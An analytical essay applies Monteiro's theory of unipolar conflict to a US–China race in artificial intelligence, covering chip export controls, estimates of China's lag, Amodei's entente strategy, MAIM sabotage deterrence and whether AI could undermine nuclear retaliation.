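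In *The Multipolar Delusion*, the Indian scholar C. Raja Mohan (2026) argues the opposite, that the United States is still the only pole. He accepts that power is more widely spread than in 1991, but says a pole must be able to project force globally, anchor alliances and absorb shocks to the whole system. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of the American one, and its armed forces lack the bases and allies to operate worldwide. When Washington raised tariffs on nearly every country in 2025, only China retaliated. It restricted exports of rare-earth elements and won a truce, but could not get American limits on chip sales lifted.

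Much of this is an argument about definitions. Monteiro had already had it with Christopher Layne, a political scientist who reviewed his book in the discussion by Wohlforth and colleagues. Layne objected that Monteiro excluded China by requiring a great power to be able to sustain military operations outside its own region. Prussia and Habsburg Austria could not do that, yet historians call both great powers. Layne thought the early Soviet Union would fail the test too. Monteiro replied that Soviet forces could reach Western Europe and the Middle East from the start of the Cold War, and that definitions can only be more or less useful. He thought his own captured something important, which was that the United States did not have to worry about a Chinese military response when it decided to invade Afghanistan and Iraq.

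Neither China nor Russia fought for Iran or Venezuela, so on that narrower question less had changed by 2026 than talk of a new era suggests. But the war with Iran weakened the American position against China. Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026) point out in *The Unipolar Delusion* that the United States moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf and used up cruise missiles it had set aside for the Pacific. An American war can therefore weaken the United States against a rival even if the rival does nothing to help the target. This is a weaker constraint than a sponsor would impose, and it evidently did not stop the war, but it is more than Washington had to consider in 2003.

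### Would any strong state do the same?

Even if the United States became more warlike after 1989, weak states' loss of a superpower sponsor may not be the reason. In the 2015 discussion, Michael Beckley argued that the commitment problem arises between any two hostile states when one is much stronger. It also existed when there were two superpowers, and both regularly clashed with weak states.

Beckley added that a unipole has less reason to care when weak states defy it. During the Cold War almost any country could matter, because a defiant government might damage one superpower's prestige or join the other's camp. Without a rival, a defiant weak state is only a nuisance. Other states might then more readily believe a unipole's promise not to attack, since they can see how little it has at stake. In Beckley's view, Monteiro noticed that the unipole had become more able to fight but overlooked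 that it had become less interested in doing so.

The two-period model of preventive war shows how far the stakes would have to fall for this objection to hold. The prize in that model is worth 1, so *c* is the unipole's cost of fighting divided by the value of what is at stake. Monteiro argues that the loss of a sponsor lowers the cost, and Beckley argues that it lowers the stakes as well. In the earlier example, losing the sponsor cut *c* from 0.9 to 0.1, and the unipole fought whenever *c* was below 0.8. To cancel that effect, the stakes would have to shrink to an eighth of their former size. Such a large drop seems unlikely in the Gulf, because of its oil, but plausible in Somalia.

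Monteiro answered that commitment problems always exist but vary in strength, and that the lack of a sponsor makes them worse on both sides. But the invasion of Iraq was the only war he could attribute to this, and he asked whether one war in a quarter of a century was a lot. The strikes on Iran in 2025 arguably strengthen his case.

### The temptation to use power

Layne agreed with Monteiro that unipolarity leads to war, but blamed the unipole. He argued that a state with overwhelming force and nobody to check it will find reasons to use that force, especially when the risks look small. He called this the "unipole's temptation", and listed Panama, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo among the places where it had led the United States to intervene, few of which Washington had ever considered vital.

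He also gave two reasons why a unipole might fight where it has little at stake. The first is that winning wars earns prestige, which discourages potential rivals. The second is that allies such as Germany and Japan will continue to go without nuclear weapons only if they trust American protection, so Washington fights in unimportant places to show that it keeps its word. His argument has some support from Donald Rumsfeld, who said in 2005 that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were a vivid example for any country thinking of making mischief.

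For Beckley, low stakes keep the unipole at home, but for Layne they hardly matter if the war looks easy enough. *Grand Strategy* (McCallion 2025), a paper from a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, suggests how both could be partly right. The paper argues that the United States starts wars it does not need because no rival can stop it. Since the wars are unnecessary, the public will not bear heavy losses for long, and the wars go badly. Low stakes would then make Americans give up on a war sooner, but would not stop them from starting it. In 1993 Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, expressed the prevailing readiness to use force when she asked General Colin Powell what was the point of having such a superb military "if we can't use it".

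Monteiro replied that the temptation was close to his own idea of offensive dominance, except that he had specified when a unipole would choose it. He also objected that the "very nature" of a unipole does not change from year to year, so it cannot explain why wars start in some years and not others. The objection is fair, but it also applies to his own theory, since Iraq and North Korea both lacked a great-power sponsor throughout the 1990s. Monteiro avoids this problem by letting the unipole's strategy vary, and Layne could do the same with how easy a war looks beforehand.

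Monteiro predicted that significant conflict would continue for as long as American power remained preponderant. Wohlforth was more hopeful in his 2012 reply. He noted that after Korea and Vietnam, Washington turned to proxy wars and covert operations even though the distribution of power had not changed, and he suggested that it might learn a similar lesson from Iraq. The United States did avoid invading another country for over a decade, which fits his suggestion, but it still went to war with Iran.

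### What evidence would help

All three explanations allow for a unipole that fights often, so counting American wars for more years will not settle the question. It would be better to take every hostile pair of one great power and one weak state since 1816 and check whether war was more common when no other great power could sponsor the weak state. Monteiro expects that it was. If Beckley is right, having a possible sponsor should make little difference once we account for how much the stronger state cared about the dispute.

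Wohlforth suggested looking for cases from different systems that are otherwise as alike as possible, and Cuba before and after 1991 comes close. While the Soviet Union protected Cuba, the United States backed an invasion by exiles in 1961 and came close to war over Soviet missiles in 1962. Cuba lost its protector in 1991 and stayed hostile, yet the United States did not attack it in the two decades Monteiro studied. This fits Beckley's argument well, since Cuba mattered less to Washington once it was no longer a Soviet base. Iraq fits Monteiro's argument better, because the United States fought it only after Soviet support had gone. Other factors complicate both cases, since Cuba had no nuclear programme after 1991 and Iraq had invaded a neighbour.

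A test of Layne's argument would examine what the target had done and what the attacker expected to lose. In Monteiro's theory of defensive dominance, the weak state must first arm or try to change the status quo, whereas Layne's unipole may attack a country that has done neither if victory looks easy. Casualty forecasts are useful evidence of expected losses because officials write them down before the outcome is known. Clinton's restraint over North Korea in 1994, when commanders expected heavy losses, fits Layne's argument. The war over Kuwait fits less well, since Bush went ahead despite grim forecasts. Venezuela in 2026 looks more like a case of a unipole tempted by an easy victory. It had seized no territory and had no known nuclear weapons programme, and Mohan describes how quickly Washington moved to pull it away from Beijing and Moscow afterwards.

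The clearest test would come if China began to protect states like Iran. Monteiro would expect American attacks on them to become rarer because each would risk a war with another great power. Layne would expect the same because another power could then check the United States. Beckley's argument implies that such attacks could become more likely, because a weak state with a Chinese patron would matter to Washington again, as Cuba did in 1961.

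## How a state that leads in AI could try to lock in its lead

China may one day be strong enough to protect states like Iran from American attack. It is also the only country close to the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). A rival would have needed decades to match the kinds of American power Monteiro studied, such as the fleet and overseas bases, but the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only months. If AI speeds up weapons development and economic growth as much as many of its developers expect, a lead of months could matter more than the fleet. The leading state may then try to lock in its lead by stopping others from catching up, instead of only moving faster than they do.

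### Why a lead might last

Technological leads usually fade as knowledge spreads. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, for example, lasted four years. A lead in AI could last longer because AI systems can do part of the work of improving AI. A laboratory with better models would do more research, use the results to build even better models, and widen its lead over a rival that started only a little later.

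The size of this effect is uncertain. Even if AI did most of a laboratory's research, a shortage of something else, such as chips for experiments, could hold back the laboratory's progress.

The same lead in months also gives a larger advantage when the technology is moving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to one month, a leader with the same 4.4-month lead could complete tasks about 21 times as long as its rival could (2^4.4).

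Computing power is another possible source of a lasting lead. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips for training advanced models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15 percent. Revenue may reinforce this advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argued that closed laboratories could use feedback from their customers to train better models, and that the long-run contest depended more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment.

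Even a short lead in AI might give a state a military advantage. In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and kept their methods secret. A government that learned of such a weakness months before anyone else could read many of other people's encrypted messages. But the advantage would shrink as other countries changed their encryption, so a state would need to keep making such discoveries to stay ahead.

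### How far behind is China?

Most estimates of the US lead in AI compare closed American models with the best open-weight models, which are mainly Chinese. This is an imperfect comparison of the two countries because American companies also release open models and laboratories in both countries keep some work private.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a proprietary model reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. It had earlier estimated three months.

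The gap looks larger on tests that developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, knowingly or not. The gap is also larger in cyber operations, which matter more to a defence ministry than most school-style exams do. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, six to seven months behind.

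None of this yet looks like a runaway lead. If American laboratories were already compounding their advantage, the lag should be growing quickly, and a change from three months to four is too small to show that. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is probably too optimistic, because some of their speed comes from copying stronger models, and a developer cannot overtake the leader by copying it.

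### Ways to hold others back

The main American tool is export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In its client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes a policy that expanded "in fits and starts". One reversal came in January 2026 when, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Washington stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case. Among other conditions, the rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped shipments of any given chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers.

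Chips are only useful to a rival that also knows how to train a good model. One shortcut is to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. In January 2025, a US rule put closed model weights under export control for the first time, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule and, according to Morrison Foerster, formally removed the category in November 2026. American law against theft still applies, but in practice protecting weights depends heavily on the companies' own security.

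The other shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A Chinese developer can do this by buying access to an American model and asking it millions of questions. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that the growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls, since it lets developers build on capabilities that someone else has paid for. American companies try to block it by detecting suspicious customers and closing their accounts. They have commercial reasons to do this, but it also enforces a national lead. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the companies and the US government were clamping down at the same time.

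### The rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies could also get around the chip controls by renting time on American chips in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department's new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any such data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The department will review applications case by case.

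Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, at one data centre or several linked ones. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Leading laboratories train on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule also covers projects far below the frontier. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to online users.

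The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies controls on advanced chips by the military uses of AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order. These uses include better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The controls also affect countries that are not rivals. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, because the US government thinks the chips might end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. The bureau says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

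Early reports suggest that the controls will slow Chinese laboratories considerably. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, said Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. If each new model still came as close to the frontier at release as before, a one-year interval would make Moonshot's newest model six months old on average instead of three, adding about three months to its average lag. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters (a measure of size), in November. One source blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

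These were forecasts made a week after the rule took effect, and companies under pressure often adapt. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs like models about three or four times as large. The controls may therefore delay Chinese developers but also give them a reason to find ways to use fewer American chips.

The US and Chinese governments describe the rule differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls. China's foreign ministry, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to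 advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry threatening countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests".

### Proposals for a lasting advantage

The best-known plan is the "entente" strategy that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its effort to promote democracy. As the coalition grew, its remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand. Judging by Monteiro's count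 of American wars after 1991, such a period may be less peaceful than the phrase implies.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the world would be unipolar at least for a time, with only the United States and its allies having the most powerful models. AI that helps build better AI might then turn this temporary lead into a lasting one. He said the aim was to keep China from military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still opposed selling China chips, but warned that democratic governments could turn powerful AI against their own citizens.

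Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related case in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He wanted the United States to have a large enough lead to slow down when safety required it, and thought a lead of a year or two would be much safer than a month or two. By most of the 2026 estimates, the actual lead is closer to a month or two.

The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024) that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so a coalition that won the race would lose control along with everyone else. If he is right, a longer lead helps only if the leader uses the extra time to solve that problem. But a government that has just spent heavily to get ahead may find it hard to stop.

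Some American officials have preferred to keep China dependent on American technology. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American products, while holding back the best chips. The January 2026 rule on H200 chips fits that approach fairly well, but the November rule works against it by pushing Chinese companies to look for other suppliers.

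### Does this count as defending the status quo?

These policies have different aims, although their supporters describe most of them as staying ahead:

- **Keeping a lead** means holding the gap roughly constant while both sides advance. The cap on H200 sales works a little like this, because Chinese companies may buy more as American ones do.
- **Widening a lead** means making the gap larger. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible".
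- **Denying the technology** means keeping others from having it, even if they are no threat to overtake the leader. A limit equivalent to 760 H100s comes close to this, though companies can still apply for licences.

Keeping a lead fits defensive dominance best, since a constant gap preserves the distribution of power. Maximizing the gap changes that distribution in the leader's favour, which is how Monteiro defines offensive dominance. An export ban is hard to classify because it can widen the gap, hold it constant, or only slow its closure, depending on how fast the other side would have progressed without the ban.

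Export controls also fall partly under the economic side of Monteiro's theory, in which a unipole chooses whether to contain or accommodate other countries' growth. He assumes that states want survival and wealth, and need wealth to survive in the long run. China's nuclear arsenal protects it from conquest but does not protect its growth. In his summary for the discussion by Wohlforth and colleagues, he therefore predicted that a rising major power would build up its forces against a unipole that tried to contain its economy, even if the unipole did not try to change any borders. He attributed China's decision to remain a regional military power to American accommodation of its economic growth.

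Whether chip controls amount to economic containment depends on how much AI matters to the economy. If AI is mainly a military technology, the controls resemble a ban on selling missile parts. They cover one industry, and the rest of the enormous trade between the two countries continues. But people who argue for locking in a lead usually assume that AI will transform whole economies. If they are right, restricting AI restricts growth in general, as China's commerce ministry implied when it spoke of development interests. Supporters therefore cannot easily argue both that AI is important enough to justify the controls and that China should treat them as a narrow security measure. Amodei tries to get around this problem by offering to share AI's benefits, but China would have to trust the coalition to keep supplying them.

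Michael Beckley's objection to Monteiro offers a better defence of the controls. In 2015 he argued that China would build up its forces whether or not Washington accommodated its growth, because it wanted Taiwan, disputed islands and fewer American alliances near its coast. Its defence budget had already risen 170 percent in a decade. If accommodation does not lead to restraint, the United States loses little by ending it. Monteiro replied that much of the build-up was meant to keep American forces from operating freely near China, a much smaller aim than challenging them worldwide. The controls after 2022 cannot easily settle this dispute, since a larger Chinese build-up could be a response to them or the continuation of an existing plan.

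A lead that widened by itself would be even harder to classify. If AI sped up AI research enough, the United States could transform the distribution of power without restricting any exports. Monteiro's definitions depend on what the unipole is trying to do, so an unintended change would not count as offensive dominance, though the result would be much the same for China. China could even describe an effort to catch up as defending the status quo, since it would be restoring the earlier balance. Kosovo raised a similar problem, because each side could define the status quo by the date that suited it.

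Amodei's full proposal goes beyond defence on any reading. He wants to draw more countries into a democratic coalition and leave its adversaries no good choice but to join, which would change alignments as well as the distribution of power. In its 1992 draft, the Pentagon also hoped to persuade potential rivals not to compete, but it did not expect them to change sides. If the coalition succeeded completely, its leader might even become a hegemon, a case Monteiro's theory does not cover.

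The two-period model of preventive war suggests that locking in a lead could keep the peace, because the stronger state would have less reason to attack first if controls kept its opponent from gaining much by arming. China's nuclear weapons already make an American attack on it very unlikely, so this benefit would matter mainly for weaker states. The model leaves out what the weaker state might do before the gap becomes too large to close. A government that expects to be much weaker in five years has a reason to act now, as Saddam Hussein thought he did in 1990.

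## Who would resist an AI leader, and by what means

In Monteiro's theory, the strong state starts preventive wars by attacking a weak one before it can arm. But an AI leader, meaning a state whose lead in advanced AI brings or promises a large military and economic advantage, would be growing stronger, so the states falling behind it would have a reason to attack early.

### When the follower is losing ground

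The two-period model of preventive war fits this case if the follower takes the unipole's old place, as the side that will be weaker later. Suppose the follower has a 40 percent chance of winning a war now (*p* = 0.4) and would have a 5 percent chance once the leader has pulled away (*p′* = 0.05). Both sides expect AI to shape everything that comes afterwards, so the second period counts four times as much as the first (*d* = 4). The outcome then depends on *c*, the follower's cost of fighting:

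| Situation | *c* | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader cannot retaliate severely | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1 | Follower attacks |
| Leader can retaliate with nuclear weapons | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Follower waits |

In the top row, the follower attacks even if the leader offers it everything in dispute today, because it fears the second period, when the leader would have no reason to leave it anything. In the bottom row, the follower waits even though it expects to have almost nothing later. It switches from attacking to waiting when the cost of fighting passes 1, the value of the entire first-period prize.

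The numbers are only illustrative, but at a cost of 0.3, attacking makes sense for a follower only if its chance of winning now is better than 26 percent. A close rival might believe it has that chance. A weak state would probably lose whenever it fought, so it does better to wait. This suggests that the pressure for preventive war falls mainly on China, and possibly on Russia.

A state that already had the most powerful AI might also attack others first to keep it for itself. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He also warns against assuming that China would want to attack at all. It might let American laboratories do the expensive pioneering work, steal the results and try to put them to use faster.

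### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A follower that does not want a war could try to damage the leader's AI projects instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a theory of deterrence based on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

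Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could threaten the survival of every other state. A state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, including itself. In their view, rivals would disable the project before either could happen, and because every government can foresee this, few would try to get a monopoly. They call this standoff, which they think already exists, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

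They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. spying on a developer's staff, devices and messages;
2. covert sabotage, such as making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. missile or bomb attacks on the same targets;
5. threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They imagine one AI researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a person, copied ten thousand times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A rival that started a few months behind could then fall too far behind to catch up.

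The follower tries to hold the stronger state back instead of adding to its own strength, which in Monteiro's terms is an unusual kind of balancing.

One of the most common objections to the proposal was that nobody knows where the limit lies. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, adds that rivals could not monitor such limits even if they agreed on them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that a recursion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, is a clear enough limit, and that vague threats can work too. Washington has never said how severe a cyberattack on its power grid would trigger a nuclear response,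 and no rival has tried to find out. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas the share of research that AI does rises gradually inside private companies.

Detection is a problem because a developer could hide its computers or spread them over many sites, and outsiders who found a data centre might still misjudge what its models could do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this its central criticism. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but attribute the danger to the race, which would exist without their proposals. They hope the threat of sabotage would push governments to accept inspections.

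Proponents of MAIM compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but that example seems to weaken their case. After the strikes of June 2025, inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and a much larger war followed eight months later. A government whose AI project had been sabotaged would have a similar reason to hide the next one.

Critics also asked how anyone would know who was responsible for an act of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage does not have to be traceable, since a developer that fears losing its project will be careful whoever the saboteur is. This is true of deterring the developer, but Mueller considers the developer's side and finds that a government can hardly deter an attacker that expects to remain hidden. Secrecy therefore makes sabotage more tempting. It also makes sabotage less useful as a warning, because training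 runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons and the leader might never realise that anyone had threatened it.

Open attacks would send a clearer message but could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an unregulated race would be at least as likely to escalate, and that an escalation ladder agreed in advance would give both sides chances to stop. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on both governments interpreting each step the same way during a crisis.

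I find another objection harder to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who observed that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged, so it may as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the leader would still have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less provocative methods. This is a more modest claim than the original one, since it implies a slower and more cautious race but leaves open whether the leader would give up.

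In the model, delaying the leader may also not justify the risk of an attack. If the effects of an attack last into the second period only with probability *s*, attacking is worth 0.4(1 + 4*s*) − 0.3. The follower should wait unless it thinks the effects have more than a 56 percent chance of lasting. A cyberattack that set a laboratory back three months would seldom meet that standard.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that states with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. Better security at American laboratories would remove one of those hopes. It may well be worth having anyway, but it could make a desperate follower quicker to go to war.

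### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A follower's willingness to wait depends on both sides' nuclear arsenals. The leader's arsenal deters the follower from attacking now, and the follower's own is supposed to keep it safe after it has fallen behind. If the leader could use AI to destroy or block the follower's weapons before they reached their targets, waiting would be much more dangerous.

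James Fearon, whose work on bargaining underlies the model, thinks this is unlikely. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, without having rehearsed against the real targets. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of a hundred launchers would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all.

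The defender also has many cheap countermeasures, such as using decoys, moving its launchers at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences improved greatly, it could deliver bombs by other means. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, and Fearon suggests that a very worried state might smuggle weapons into its opponent's territory in peacetime.

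Fearon concludes that even a state with a huge AI-driven economy could not safely invade a nuclear-armed state. North Korea's population is 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet it no longer needs a great-power ally to prevent an invasion. He adds that the outcome of a nuclear crisis depends heavily on which side cares enough to run the greater risk. A government fighting for survival will usually care more than a distant superpower. If he is right, China has less to fear from falling behind in AI, and neither side has much reason to attack.

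Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming attacks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, AI could make the equipment for one about ten times cheaper. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the missile's owner can always afford to build more. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would reverse, and the leader could put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit to stop any missiles that survived its first attack. Cheap radar satellites could follow mobile launchers and sometimes detect the wakes of submarines. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a leader less reluctant to use them.

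Pimpale supports the cost estimate with the accounts of two American rocket companies, but their figures also show how hard a tenfold saving would be. Research and overheads made up between about half and 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, the $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million to produce. To reach $1 million, AI would also have to cut production costs by at least two-thirds. Some of this is plausible. Pimpale notes that an instrument satellites use to find their orientation can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But the saving would depend on manufacturing and testing as much as on design, and Fearon expects the first two to slow the leader down.

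The leader would also need years to build and launch a fleet of satellites and interceptors, and in that time a rival only months behind in AI would get cheaper engineering too. Pimpale's scenario is most convincing if the gap in AI becomes very wide and stays that way.

Part of the disagreement may come from a lack of contact between nuclear and AI experts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about AI and nuclear deterrence, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy discussed how nuclear specialists do not always follow the latest advances in AI. Governments have the same problem and may act on a mistaken view. Mueller thinks that what leaders believe about AI will matter more for peace than what it can do. Pimpale expects a worried follower, long before anyone could disarm it, to enlarge its arsenal and prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack. Fearon also expects costly and possibly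 dangerous countermeasures. A false belief that AI was about to defeat nuclear deterrence could therefore cause many of the same dangers as a true one.

### States without nuclear weapons

A minor power has little to gain from attacking an AI leader directly. If it refuses to accommodate the leader, it needs protection, and its choices resemble those of Iraq in 1990, which had neither nuclear weapons nor a great power willing to defend it.

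China is the obvious sponsor. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. AI assistance avoids one of the difficulties Monteiro expects major powers to have. Russia could not fly reinforcements to Kosovo in 1999 because other countries closed their airspace, but China can send a model anywhere over the internet. It could also supply engineers and computing power without risking soldiers.

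Such help might make a minor power richer or better at defending its networks, but it would not stop a bombing campaign. China did not fight for Iran, one of its oil suppliers, in 2026, and a partnership in AI gives it no stronger reason to fight for anyone else. A client would also depend on China, which needs advanced chips for itself.

Open-weight models offer more independence because no supplier can withdraw a copy a government has already downloaded. The best are only months behind the leading closed models, so a minor power could have better AI than any great power had a year or two earlier. But its neighbours can download the same files, and it still needs chips to run them at scale. Iraq had a similar problem in 1991, when most of its tanks were Soviet or Chinese designs that many countries could buy. They were little use against an opponent with better sensors and complete control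 of the air.

If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would remain the best protection even against a state far ahead in AI. A minor power that wants them has to survive the years before they are ready, and Iran was attacked during those years. Fearon thinks AI might make nuclear or radiological weapons easier to acquire, but it would presumably also make a secret programme easier to find by improving the analysis of satellite images and intercepted messages. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

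Biological and chemical weapons might look like a quicker substitute. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will make them accessible to far more people. Fearon worries less about governments than about small groups and laboratory accidents, since a government can expect retaliation and must protect its own population from whatever it releases. A desperate regime might still threaten to use these weapons, much as North Korea threatened Seoul with artillery.

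Great powers may cooperate to deny minor powers these options. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States and China to deter each other while jointly keeping advanced chips from "rogue actors", which include terrorists and "small pariah states". Many of Monteiro's recalcitrant minor powers would count as rogue actors. Iraq lost Soviet protection in 1990 partly because Moscow wanted good relations with Washington. Better relations between Washington and Beijing could likewise make war between them less likely and leave a state like Iran more isolated.

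The comparison with Iraq also suggests why a minor power might act rashly. Saddam Hussein had a reason to wait, because he thought American dominance would soon fade. A government that expected an AI leader's advantage to keep growing would have no such reason. It could not hope to defeat the leader, but it might seize territory from a neighbour or rush to finish a nuclear bomb before the leader became strong enough to stop it.

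### The point at which Monteiro's theory stops

Monteiro's theory covers only some outcomes of an AI race. He treats the distribution of power between the unipole and the major powers as fixed, and sets aside the question of how a unipole might become a hegemon, meaning a state that can control how all other states behave abroad.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of AI-based superiority, which help locate this limit. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat opponents in conventional or cyber warfare but would still have to respect their nuclear weapons. Monteiro's theory fits this case well, since the leader would be an unusually strong unipole. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome nuclear deterrence and might dictate terms to everyone.

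A leader that could reliably destroy every Chinese and Russian warhead might still be unable to control the foreign policy of nearly two hundred governments. China and Russia would become minor powers in Monteiro's ranking, because neither could deter the leader. Until the leader gained that control, every other state would lack both a deterrent of its own and a great power able to protect it. Most would probably accommodate the leader, as most minor powers do, but those that did not would include some very large countries. The theory would therefore predict a particularly dangerous period just before the leader gained control of other states' foreign policy, when the theory would stop applying.

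### What might lower resistance

The model gives a rough estimate of how much reassurance a follower would need. In the case where fighting costs 0.3, the follower would not attack if it could count on keeping 17.5 percent of the later prize, because waiting would then be worth as much as the 1.7 it could get from war. That is a modest concession for a leader that expects to dominate the second period. But if the follower thinks the promise has only an even chance of lasting, the leader has to promise 35 percent. If the follower thinks the chance is below 17.5 percent, even a promise of the whole later prize would not prevent an attack.

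The leader could share the benefits of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that economic growth and better relations would eventually allow several countries to develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision and with an agreed division of the gains. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. But a leader could cut off access to models running on its own computers whenever it wanted. Giving the follower the chips and model weights would be much harder to reverse, but it would also give away a good part of the lead and might even make the follower better able to attack.

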